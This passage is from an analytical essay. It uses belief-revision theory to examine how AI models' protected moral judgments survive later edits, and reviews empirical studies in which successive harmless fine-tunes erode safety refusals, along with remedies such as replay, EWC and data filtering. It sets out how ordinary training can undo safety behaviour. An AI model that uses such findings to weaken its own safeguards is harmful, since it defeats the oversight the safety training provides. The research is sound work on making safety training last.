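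Sets with infinitely many worlds raise a further difficulty. Suppose the answer to some question is a whole number, and each edit says "the answer is at most *k*". A system starts by believing that the answer is 3 when it is really 8. Every correct edit has a *k* of at least 8, which is consistent with 3, so a rule that keeps its beliefs whenever an edit is consistent with them never corrects the error. The remedy is to rank each number as less plausible than the next, but then no world is the most plausible. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM-like rule is universal if the starting ordering must have a top level. This result doesn't affect examples with finitely many worlds.

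### Why natural and restrained revision fail the test

Natural revision can't learn the three worlds from any starting ordering. If 11 is correct, the only edit that arrives is true in both 11 and 00 and never separates them, so 11 must start strictly above 00. By the same reasoning, so must 10. But then 00 can never reach the top, because each finding is also true in a world ranked above it. If 00 is correct and the committees take turns, the top two worlds keep changing places:

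11 | 10 | 00, then 10 | 11 | 00, then 11 | 10 | 00

Every edit is correct, and the system holds the mistaken rule throughout.

None of the learning-theoretic studies discussed here tests restrained revision. Kelly's paper predates it by eight years, Baltag and colleagues consider only conditioning, lexicographic and natural revision, and Baccini and colleagues leave open which orderings suit other rules. But the three-world example shows that restrained revision, too, is not universal. Since it satisfies C1, it never reorders two worlds that both satisfy an edit, so 11 and 10 must again start above 00. Condition (DR) then keeps them there, because 00 is never among the most plausible worlds for either finding.

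Kelly also showed, in Aravanis's summary, that strict forms of minimal change can lead to "inductive amnesia", where a revision method can predict the future only if it can't remember the past. Under natural revision, a system that starts with all four worlds tied retains every correct edit but has no expectations about what comes next. Suppose instead that it starts with definite expectations, in the ordering 11 | 10 | 01 | 00, and that 00 is correct. As after the faulty training run, a lesson in ¬*q* makes the system lose ¬*p* and hold *p* again. If the two lessons keep alternating, the mistaken rule returns every time ¬*q* arrives, even though the system has repeatedly been taught ¬*p*. The same happens under restrained revision.

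### When natural revision does succeed

Baccini and colleagues prove that natural revision succeeds whenever the edits can conclusively identify the correct world, meaning that each world has a finite set of edits that are all true in it and not all true in any other. The system can start with every world tied. The correct world then stays at the top level because it satisfies every edit, and each rival leaves that level when an edit arrives that is false in it. The three-world example doesn't meet the condition, because anything the committees could truthfully report in 11 is also true in 00.

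The condition is always met if there are finitely many worlds and the negation of every possible edit is also a possible edit. Baltag and colleagues' four-world example, meant to show natural revision failing in such a case, leaves some of the negations out of its list of edits. The later theorem rules out any finite example. Natural revision can still fail when there are infinitely many worlds.

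This success depends on a starting ordering that protects nothing. Suppose the possible edits are *p*, ¬*p*, *q* and ¬*q*, and all four worlds are under consideration. Baccini and colleagues find that natural revision then has only one suitable starting ordering, the one in which all four worlds tie. The running example, 11 10 | 01 00, is unsuitable. If 00 is correct and the system learns ¬*q* once and only ¬*p* thereafter, it ends with 01 and 00 tied on top and never recovers ¬*q*. Lexicographic revision learns these four worlds from any ordering, because the two edits that are correct for each world together rule out the other three.

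Restrained revision does better than natural revision here. Starting from 11 10 | 01 00, it learns all four worlds, because the first lesson about *q* also breaks the tie between 01 and 00. But if the initial ordering has no ties, as in 11 | 10 | 01 | 00, it fails for the same reason as natural revision.

### Hearing the same true statement again

Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, study streams in which a statement may concern the system's own beliefs. Their example is a pollster, Charles, who thinks that Mary will most probably vote Democrat, failing that won't vote, and least probably will vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. Charles keeps hearing the same rumour: "Either Mary will vote Republican, or your belief about whether she will vote Democrat is wrong." Under natural revision, his ordering changes as follows:

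Start: Democrat | no vote | Republican

After the rumour: no vote | Democrat | Republican

After the rumour again: Democrat | no vote | Republican

The rumour is true every time he hears it, yet he goes round this cycle forever. Under lexicographic revision he reaches the truth in two steps:

After the rumour: no vote | Republican | Democrat

After the rumour again: Republican | Democrat | no vote

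Baltag and Smets prove that with finitely many worlds, beliefs under lexicographic revision eventually stop changing if every edit is true when it arrives. The correct world satisfies every edit, so a world that violates one falls below it permanently, and a world already below it stays there. Each time the beliefs change, at least one top-ranked world has violated the edit and fallen in this way, so there are fewer changes than worlds. If the edits together rule out every other world, the system ends up believing the whole truth.

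A judgment's entrenchment can keep changing after the judgment itself has settled, because the lower levels of the ordering may never stabilize. In a variant of the example, Charles comes to believe, correctly and permanently, that Mary will vote Republican, while the other two worlds keep swapping places below that one.

Baltag and Smets see a general tension in which more conservative rules make it harder to get closer to the truth, even when all the information received is true. The example of the committees shows the same tension, though it includes no statement about the system's own beliefs.

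### The argument that protection costs correction

Applied to a protected moral judgment, these results support the following argument:

1. The operator keeps a fully protected judgment through every compatible edit.
2. The judgment *p* is fully protected and mistaken.
3. Every edit is correct, and each is compatible with *p*.
4. The system therefore never gives up *p*, even if the edits together contradict it.

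Premise 1 is the persistence theorem for natural and restrained revision. Premise 2 can be true because a false judgment can also be fully protected.

Premise 3 limits the argument. By Success, a single correct lesson in ¬*p* or a combined report of both committees' findings removes the mistake, at least for the moment. In the three-world example, one combined report would remove it permanently, because it would put 00 on top and every later finding is true there. Protection does its lasting damage when the case against *p* arrives in pieces. Moral arguments often arrive that way, with one person pointing out what a rule implies and someone else, perhaps years later, showing that the implication is unacceptable.

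One might reply that this is a fair price for keeping correct judgments safe. But if all the edits are correct, lexicographic revision keeps those safe too:

**If *p* is fully protected at the start and every edit is correct, lexicographic revision gives up *p* exactly when the edits so far jointly contradict it.**

*Proof.* The edits are all true in the correct world, so they are consistent with one another, and the procedure of working backwards through them keeps them all. The system then holds whatever is true in the worlds that satisfy every edit and were most plausible at the start. If *p* is true in any world that satisfies every edit, full protection ensures that the most plausible of these are all *p*-worlds. If there is no such world, the system holds ¬*p*. ∎

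A correct *p* is never at risk under these conditions, because the correct world is a *p*-world that satisfies every edit. The extra persistence that natural and restrained revision provide is useful only if some edits are wrong.

### No agreed supply of correct moral edits

In practice, some edits will be wrong. People disagree about which moral lessons are correct, and developers have no test to settle the question. A critic can therefore object that theorems about sequences of correct edits have little to do with moral judgments.

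The theory covers some kinds of error. Baltag and colleagues consider streams with finitely many errors, where a later edit corrects each error by stating its negation. Conditioning fails on such streams, because it deletes the correct world at the first error and can't bring it back. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the list of possible edits includes their negations, because an edit no longer has any influence once its negation follows.

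Baccini and colleagues use a short stream to show that natural revision loses its guarantee even with finitely many worlds. All four worlds start tied, and the correct one is 10, in which the rule is sound and the deathbed is an exception. The stream begins with two errors, *q* and ¬*p*, and then corrects both. The table adds the results for the other two revision rules.

| Edit | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
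|---|---|---|---|
| *q* (error) | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| ¬*p* (error) | ¬*p*, *q* | ¬*p*, *q* | ¬*p*, *q* |
| *p* | *p*, *q* | *p*, *q* | *p*, *q* |
| ¬*q*, and repeated from then on | ¬*q*, no view on *p* | ¬*p*, ¬*q* | *p*, ¬*q* |

Nobody has questioned *p* since the developer corrected it, yet natural revision loses the correction and restrained revision brings back the original error. A conservative rule can therefore entrench a recent mistake as well as an old one.

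The objection is much stronger against errors that nobody corrects. In the example of the two committees, the starting state is 11 10 | 01 00. If 00 is correct, both findings are right, and lexicographic revision correctly gives up the rule. If 10 is correct, the first committee is wrong, and natural revision correctly keeps the rule. As in the two versions of the wildlife park story, no operator that works only from the starting state and the edits can get both cases right.

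Whether it is riskier to keep the protected judgment *p* or to give it up depends on how reliable the new findings are and how many it takes to contradict *p*. If it takes seven findings, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is about 48 per cent, before counting any evidence for *p*. Lexicographic revision still gives up *p* after the seventh finding. If two such findings are enough to contradict *p*, the chance that both are right is 81 per cent, and keeping *p* would require substantial other evidence in its favour.

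A developer who protects *p* is in effect betting that *p* is more reliable than the combined edits that would overturn it. She is wrong in the cases covered by the premise about correct edits, so the argument doesn't show that she should prefer lexicographic revision.

### Harm before the beliefs settle

Identification in the limit also places no bound on how long a mistake lasts. The second committee might not report until after a thousand other edits, and the stream would still count as complete. With ten basic judgments, the proof for lexicographic revision allows up to 1,023 changes of belief. Baltag and Smets stress that an agent using this rule may never know that her beliefs have reached the truth, even if she knows that every statement she receives is true. A developer therefore can't wait for the system to settle before using it.

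A revision method that fails the test may do less harm over a limited period than one that passes. After the faulty training run that taught ¬*p*, for instance, natural revision restored *p* through an unrelated correction, while lexicographic revision kept rejecting *p* until someone taught it again. If no one had done so for a year, the hospital's system would have recommended benevolent deception all that time, and the stream would still count as a success under learning theory.

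The test also treats all mistakes alike. A hospital might think that wrongly deceiving patients is worse than withholding a comforting falsehood that would have been acceptable, because patients who discover a deception may stop trusting their doctors. It could then reasonably protect a rule against deception even while thinking the rule somewhat more likely to be mistaken than not. A plausibility ordering doesn't represent this judgment about the consequences of each mistake.

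These points count against choosing a revision method by its long-run behaviour alone, but they don't justify a permanent mistake. If both committees are right, a system using lexicographic revision is wrong about the rule only until both have reported, whereas one using natural revision is wrong for as long as it is in use.

### If moral judgments are neither true nor false

The proofs require one fixed world in which every edit holds, but they don't require moral truth. That world could be the outlook that a person or community would accept after full reflection. An edit or protected judgment is then correct if it belongs to that outlook and mistaken otherwise. The whole argument still holds on this reading, but the disagreement is now about whose reflection counts and whether it would lead to a single outlook.

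If there is no such outlook, perhaps because people's values keep shifting or because different committees represent different values, the system's beliefs have nothing to converge to. Keeping *p* is then not an error, and the truth-tracking results give no reason to abandon it.

A weaker objection about coherence remains. If a developer accepts both committees' findings, her commitments imply ¬*p*, whether or not any of them is true. Under natural or restrained revision, she can't pass those commitments on by teaching the findings separately. She can teach ¬*p* directly, but only after she notices that her commitments imply it.

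## Evidence from models fine-tuned many times in succession

In the theory, each edit is a sentence. Developers mostly change an AI model's values by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a set of examples, and those examples are not labeled with the sentence they teach. Whether a fine-tune behaves like an edit is therefore an empirical question.

Suppose for the moment that it does. Let *h* be "it is right to refuse requests for help in causing serious harm". A developer teaches a model *h* and then fine-tunes it on medical exam questions, legal problems and computer code. The three operators make these predictions:

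| Operator | What happens to *h* | What happens to the latest lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | The model loses it once the later fine-tunes jointly contradict it | It outranks everything earlier |
| Natural | If fully protected, it survives every fine-tune compatible with it | It is the first to go in any conflict |
| Restrained | As under natural revision | It survives unrelated fine-tunes if it broke the relevant ties |

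Developers usually give a model its safety training shortly before release, so *h* may be the last thing the model learned before its first fine-tune. In that case, natural revision would protect *h* only weakly.

Every AGM operator satisfies Preservation, so a fine-tune that conflicts with nothing the model holds should remove nothing. Exam questions about drug doses don't seem to conflict with *h* or anything else the model holds, so after fine-tuning on them the model should refuse harmful requests exactly as before.

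### Refusals after harmless fine-tunes

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model with seven billion parameters, on five subjects in a row. Each run in the main sequence used 5,000 ordinary examples from one subject. After each run they measured a safety score, on which higher is better, and averaged it over five repetitions of the experiment:

| Stage | Safety score |
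|---|---|
| Start | 91.4 |
| After medicine | 78.3 |
| After law | 61.5 |
| After code | 43.6 |
| After finance | 32.7 |
| After science | 24.9 |

The refusal rate of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three subjects. Llama-2's decline slows towards the end, which the researchers put down to its refusal rate approaching a floor of around 20.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models four times in sequence, on general instructions, school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. They measured safety by the share of 520 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Averaged over the four stages, the share was 36.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Before any fine-tuning, it was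 2.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 3.2 per cent for Llama-3.1. These averages don't show whether the damage grew with every run, although the researchers attribute the wide spread around them to differences between the stages.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied only one fine-tune after safety training, but they did the safety training themselves. They trained a version of Llama-2-7B without its usual safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned the model on a single skill. Averaged over three test sets, it answered 66.0 per cent of harmful requests unsafely after mathematics, 46.4 per cent after code and 6.2 per cent after learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

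All three groups found that harmless training weakens safety behaviour, but they disagree about how much, and Guo and colleagues' figures need some caution. Their score is supposed to average the refusal rate, a truthfulness test and a bias test. A starting value of 91.4 would then require at least 74 on the truthfulness test, even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias. The newer models in Bach and colleagues' experiments score between about 38 and 50 on a test of the same name, though the scoring may differ. Guo and colleagues also use 91.4 as the starting refusal rate when they set the alarm threshold for their own method, so the figures may be refusal rates rather than averages. Their paper also proposes an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, which looks better when ordinary fine-tuning does worse.

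The models are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and most are now old. In all these sequences, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

### Did Preservation fail, or did the data teach something else?

Preservation seems to fail at the first step. A medical fine-tune changes weights that also affect whether the model refuses, so it can weaken refusals even though no training example contradicts them. On this view, a fine-tune isn't a revision in the AGM sense, and the persistence theorems don't apply to it.

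A defender of the theory can reply that the data contained an implicit edit. Every request in an ordinary training set gets an answer, so the examples may teach "always comply" along with the medical content. If they do, Preservation doesn't apply, because "always comply" contradicts *h*, and Success requires the model to give up *h*.

There is some evidence that the harm comes from a conflict between the examples and the model's existing habits. Bach and colleagues measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it would push the model's weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples selected in three different ways:

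| Examples | Unsafe answers, Qwen2.5 | Unsafe answers, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Answers averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the examples with the largest gradients, 54.6 in those with medium gradients and 201.7 in those with the smallest. Many of the short answers were classifications or replies to closed questions. The researchers conclude that the large gradients arise mainly because short answers conflict with the safety-trained model's tendency to answer at length, rather than because of the examples' subject matter.

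But in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, classifying film reviews did the least damage and mathematics did the most. Short answers alone don't explain this, because the film review answers are single labels, while mathematics calls for worked solutions. "Always comply" doesn't explain it either, because neither dataset is meant to teach refusals. Perhaps the model learned to give one-word answers only to film reviews, but learned from mathematics a more general habit of working through whatever it is asked. This is a guess made after seeing the results.

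The gradual decline is also hard to reconcile with the implicit edit. If *h* is a single judgment, an edit that contradicts it removes it in one step, but Guo and colleagues' score fell by 8 to 18 points with each fine-tune. We could instead treat the refusal of each harmful request as a separate judgment, so that each fine-tune removes some of them. The implicit edit must then be something like "comply with these requests but not those", which nobody could have stated in advance.

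The main weakness of the defence is that, whatever a model loses, someone can afterwards name an edit that would have removed it, so Preservation could never fail. The defence is testable only if researchers can identify the edit before training. Gradients come closest to making this possible, since researchers can measure them beforehand and they predict the damage reasonably well. When Bach and colleagues kept only the examples with the smallest gradients throughout the four fine-tunes, unsafe answers still averaged 8.4 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 13.3 per cent for Llama-3.1, well above where the models started. Some loss remains even where the measured conflict is smallest, which favours the simpler view that Preservation fails. It doesn't settle the matter, because even these examples conflicted a little with the model's habits.

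In either case, a developer who finds nothing objectionable in the training data still can't conclude that the fine-tune is compatible with *h*. The persistence theorems for natural and restrained revision assume that every edit is compatible with *h*, and nobody yet knows how to check that for a fine-tune.

### Order and the return of lost lessons

If a set of fine-tunes were consistent with one another and with everything the model held, an AGM operator would add each one without removing anything, and the model would end with the same judgments in any order. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on medicine, law and code in all six orders. Order made little difference to the final score, which stayed between 40.5 and 44.9, but the model lost half its score in every case, whereas AGM addition would have preserved what it already held.

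Bach and colleagues got quite different results with Llama-3.1. When they fine-tuned on a random selection of examples, unsafe answers averaged 31.9 per cent when mathematics came before medicine and 7.8 per cent when medicine came first. Part of the gap could come from the averaging, because damage from an early run counts at more stages, but that effect seems too small to explain a fourfold difference. The two studies used different models and subjects, and together they don't support any general claim about order.

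The same experiments also tracked what the models had learned, which bears on the prediction that the latest lesson is the weakest. These are the scores on school mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | After mathematics | After medicine | After reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 44.1 | 40.4 |

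All three models lost some of their mathematical skill as soon as they were fine-tuned on medicine. This resembles the weak retention of new lessons under natural revision, but a revision operator would produce such a loss only if mathematics and medicine conflicted. Two of the models then recovered almost all of the skill without further mathematics training, so the medical fine-tuning had overridden it without erasing it.

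Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all allow a lesson to return when a later edit overturns whatever displaced it, so the recovery doesn't favour any one of them. It does count against the simple view that each new fine-tune makes earlier lessons harder to recover.

### Alignment elasticity

A different pattern appears if one looks further back, to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that later training tends to pull a safety-trained model back towards its pre-trained behaviour, and called this elasticity. In Bach and colleagues' summary of that work, the pull of a dataset follows the rule

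pull ∝ (size of the dataset) × (change in the model's divergence from it)

where divergence measures how far the model's outputs differ from what the dataset would lead one to expect. The pre-training text is vastly larger than any set of safety examples, so its pull is much the strongest. Ji and colleagues also found that undoing safety training gave a lower training loss than doing it, and that the rebound was stronger in larger models.

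Bach and colleagues report that after Qwen2.5 trained on the conflicting examples, those with the largest gradients, its divergence was 0.14 from the pre-trained model and 0.25 from the safety-trained one. After training on examples with mid-sized gradients, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. The conflicting examples thus left the model closer to its pre-trained behaviour, though the effect is modest and only a correlation.

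At first sight elasticity contradicts lexicographic revision, which ranks the newest lesson highest, and suits the conservative operators, which keep old rankings in place beneath the top level. The formal theory makes a more interesting prediction if safety training teaches several things at once. Let *v* be "a good answer explains itself at length", and write the value of *h* first. Suppose the pre-trained model complies with everything and answers briefly, and that safety training then teaches "*h* and *v*" as a single edit:

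Pre-trained: 00 | 01 | 11 | 10

After "*h* and *v*": 11 | 00 | 01 | 10

The developer then fine-tunes the model on short answers, which amounts to the edit ¬*v*. Short answers are compatible with *h*, since a model can refuse briefly. But the most plausible world with short answers is 00, so the model stops refusing and returns to exactly the beliefs it held before safety training.

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all give this result because they satisfy C2. Under C2, the edit ¬*v* cancels the whole package, just as the correction about appointment fees cancelled a judgment about deception. If the developer teaches *v* and *h* in separate edits, natural and restrained revision still lose *h*, but lexicographic revision keeps it.

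On this account, a harmless fine-tune can undo safety training just by contradicting some other habit that came with it, such as answering at length. It need not violate Preservation or secretly teach "always comply". Bach and colleagues' finding about short answers fits this account rather well, but the film reviews remain a problem for it. C2 also predicts a complete return to what the pre-trained model would have held after the same fine-tune, but Qwen2.5 still answered over 80 per cent of harmful requests safely after the most damaging selection of examples. A developer could test the prediction directly by fine-tuning the pre-trained and safety-trained models on the same data and comparing the results.

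Two further features of elasticity have no counterpart in the three operators. According to Ji and colleagues, models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later data opposed that training. C3 and C4 imply that an earlier lesson in *h* never makes *h* less likely to survive a later edit. A faster decline from a higher starting point is consistent with this, but the postulates would be wrong about the more heavily trained model if it ended up less safe than the other.

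The pull also depends on the amount of data. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data, so its persistence may have nothing to do with its age. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision don't account for the amount of data. Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator does so in a limited way, by adding a rank for each repetition.

### Training as revision: Aravanis's theorem

Aravanis links training and revision more directly, proving that lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction can together model the training of certain neural networks. These networks are binary, meaning their inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs counts as a world, and the network's belief set is the sentence that is true in exactly the worlds where its output is 1.

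Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, producing a sequence of belief sets K₁, K₂ and so on. By the theorem, if a condition called (SD) holds, each Kᵢ can be turned into Kᵢ₊₁ by revising it with one sentence and then contracting the result by another. Contraction withdraws a sentence by adding the most plausible worlds where it is false to the top level. Moderate contraction, the version Aravanis uses, also ranks the other worlds where the sentence is false above the remaining worlds where it is true.

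The proof chooses the sentences as follows:

1. If Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ have no worlds in common, revise by the sentence true in exactly the worlds of Kᵢ₊₁. No contraction is necessary.
2. If they have some worlds in common, revise by the sentence true in exactly those. Then contract by the sentence that is false in exactly the worlds that Kᵢ₊₁ adds.

Both recipes use Kᵢ₊₁, so whoever applies them must already know the result of the training step and chooses the edits afterwards to fit the path training took.

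In one of Aravanis's examples, a network with three inputs learns to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. At successive stages it outputs 1 for all eight combinations of inputs, then for seven, then six, and finally for the correct four. With the inputs named *a*, *b* and *c*, the recipe gives the edits "*a* or *b* or *c*", "*a* or *b*" and "at least two of *a*, *b* and *c*". The training set was the same eight labelled combinations throughout, so the edits describe what the network did with the data at each stage, and nobody could have worked them out from the data alone.

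The theorem therefore shows that a revision operator can describe such a training path. It doesn't predict the next step or show that the network follows the operator. This limitation is even clearer in an earlier theorem by Aravanis, which uses full-meet revision instead of lexicographic revision. Full-meet revision discards all old beliefs when new information conflicts with them, and under it suitable sentences exist for every training step without any condition.

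The theorem also does not favour lexicographic revision over natural or restrained revision, because its proof works for all three. The proof uses only one fact about how revision reorders worlds, CR2, which keeps the order among worlds that violate the edit, and all three satisfy it.

Condition (SD) matters most for persistence. It requires that, for any three stages in order, if the middle stage disagrees with the last about a world, the first must also disagree with the last about it. An output that goes from 0 to 1 and later back to 0 violates the condition, because the middle stage disagrees with the last about that input while the first agrees with it. (SD) therefore allows each output to change at most once. This rules out a network learning a behaviour and then losing it, so the theorem does not cover forgetting. Aravanis acknowledges that nothing in a network's design guarantees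 the condition, but considers it common in practice and illustrates it with the three-input network and another that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

### Replay as reaffirmation

The best-tested remedy for lost safety behaviour is replay, in which the developer mixes safety examples into later training. In belief revision, this corresponds to reaffirming *h*. Under lexicographic revision, *h* survives as long as the edits since its last reaffirmation are jointly consistent with it. If every fine-tune teaches *h* again, the Success postulate alone ensures the model holds *h* after each one, regardless of which revision operator applies.

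Results over a single fine-tune come close to this. Alssum and colleagues tested three methods that draw on stored safety examples, and unsafe answers stayed between 0 and 1.6 per cent, compared with up to 66 per cent without these methods. One of them, dark experience replay, also stores the safety-trained model's numerical outputs for each example and penalises the new model for departing from them. For mathematics, it needed only 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 others, and the share of mathematics problems solved fell slightly, from 24.8 to 22 per cent.

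Replay did much worse in the longer sequence. Guo and colleagues made safety examples a tenth of every training set, but the score still fell at each stage, to 82.5, 73.8, 64.8, 57.2 and 50.9. The two studies replayed different material, which may explain part of the gap. Alssum and colleagues reused examples from the set that had originally taught the model to refuse, while Guo and colleagues used a separate public dataset.

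Under the formal account, this decline should not happen. The model had just been trained on *h* again, so the decline is a failure of Success. Success also fails for ordinary skills, as when a model that has just trained on mathematics solves only a quarter of the test problems. Fine-tuning makes certain responses more likely, to a degree that depends on everything else in the training run, rather than adding a belief outright, as an edit would.

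Replay after the damage also restores less than the operators would. Guo and colleagues' own method checks the refusal rate after each fine-tune and runs a short repair on safety examples if it has dropped by more than 5 per cent of its original value. The repair ran three times in fifteen fine-tunes and raised the rate from 86.2 to 88.9 on average, below the original 91.4.

### Parameter constraints as conservative change

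Another family of remedies limits how far training may move the model's weights, much as natural revision limits changes to the ordering. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the fine-tune, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for what the model learned earlier, and λ sets the overall strength. The evidence for it is mixed:

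| Study and setting | Ordinary fine-tuning | With EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues, mathematics (unsafe answers) | 66.0% | 44.8% |
| Alssum and colleagues, code (unsafe answers) | 46.4% | 8.7% |
| Bach and colleagues, Qwen2.5 (unsafe answers) | 36.7% | 17.4% |
| Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1 (unsafe answers) | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Bach and colleagues, Qwen3 (unsafe answers) | 16.6% | 14.1% |
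| Guo and colleagues, three subjects (safety score) | 43.6 | 52.1 |

The analogy with natural revision does not extend to learning new material. Natural revision protects old judgments and still accepts every edit in full, but protecting a model's weights can make it learn less from new training. In the code experiment, where EWC reduced unsafe answers the most, the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent.

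What the constraint protects also matters. Natural revision makes the fewest changes to the ordering as a whole, but its persistence theorem depends only on keeping the *p*-worlds above the rest. The experiments suggest something similar. When Bach and colleagues only capped the size of each training step, unsafe answers for Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues instead found the directions of change that affect safety behaviour and removed them from each update. About eight directions in each layer captured most of the effect. The removal alone raised the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered performance in the subjects themselves by about four points.

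Bach and colleagues' own remedy filters the data, keeping only examples with moderate gradients, and leaves the weights unconstrained. This amounts to screening edits for compatibility before making them. Unsafe answers fell to 10.2 per cent for Qwen2.5, 18.3 per cent for Llama-3.1 and 6.0 per cent for Qwen3.

None of these remedies keeps the score constant, as the persistence theorems describe. Guo and colleagues' full method, which combines the constraint with a further penalty and occasional repairs, still lost about two points with each fine-tune and stood at 81.6 after five. Five fine-tunes are far too few to extrapolate from, but at that rate the score would reach zero in fewer than fifty. Like the operators, the remedies protect whatever the safety training taught, including any mistakes in it.

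### Refusals are not moral judgments

The three studies measure refusals, truthfulness, bias, common sense and skill at particular tasks. None tracks a model's judgment of whether an act is wrong through successive fine-tunes, so they give only indirect evidence about a judgment such as the rule against benevolent deception.

A model could stop refusing harmful requests and still say, if asked, that helping with them is wrong. Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and others that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a model learns to open with a refusal. That habit could fade without the model's moral views changing. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, the score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8 over three fine-tunes, while the safety score fell by half. If moral verdicts behave more like knowledge than like refusals, they may last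 much longer. They could also be less stable, since a verdict on a hard case may shift with the wording of the question.

The formal theory suggests an experiment. A researcher could put a model through the two-panel sequence by fine-tuning it on each panel's arguments in turn, and after each run ask it about the rule and the deathbed case in many different wordings. Natural revision predicts that the model will keep the rule throughout, lexicographic revision that it will reject the rule after the second run, and the numerical operator that it will give up the rule after several rounds.

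She would also need conditional questions, to detect when a judgment had lost its protection even though the model still affirmed it. Bach and colleagues measure something roughly similar for refusals. They change a model's weights slightly in a hundred random directions and measure how much safe behaviour survives. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on middling examples raised unsafe answers by less than four percentage points but lowered this measure of robustness from 78.5 to 65.5.

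### Values stored as text

A developer who wants the formal guarantees can keep the values outside the weights, in a written list that the model consults, and revise the list with an operator. Each edit is then a sentence, and Success and Preservation hold by construction. If the operator is natural or restrained revision, the theorem guarantees that a fully protected judgment stays in the list through fifty compatible edits.

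Such a store also lets the developer see the hidden damage. The developer can compute which judgment would be given up in a conflict, find a fragile ordering before an edit exposes it, and restore an earlier copy if a lesson turns out to be wrong.

Applying the operator may take a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, and that the approximations used in large systems may lose some of the theory's guarantees. Forty basic judgments already produce about a trillion worlds, too many to rank one by one. Almeida and Casals recommend revisiting practical programs written before AGM that lacked a systematic theory, including truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief. A store that recorded reasons could distinguish the ban on mocking a user's religion from the permission for coarse jokes, which an ordering alone treats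 alike.

If the values are written down, the developer must still choose their ordering and turn each committee's report into a sentence. The model must also act on the list. Its tendency to follow written instructions comes from training, as its refusals do, and a later fine-tune might weaken it in the same way. The model could then advise doctors to deceive their patients even though the list still contained the rule against benevolent deception, correctly revised and fully protected.
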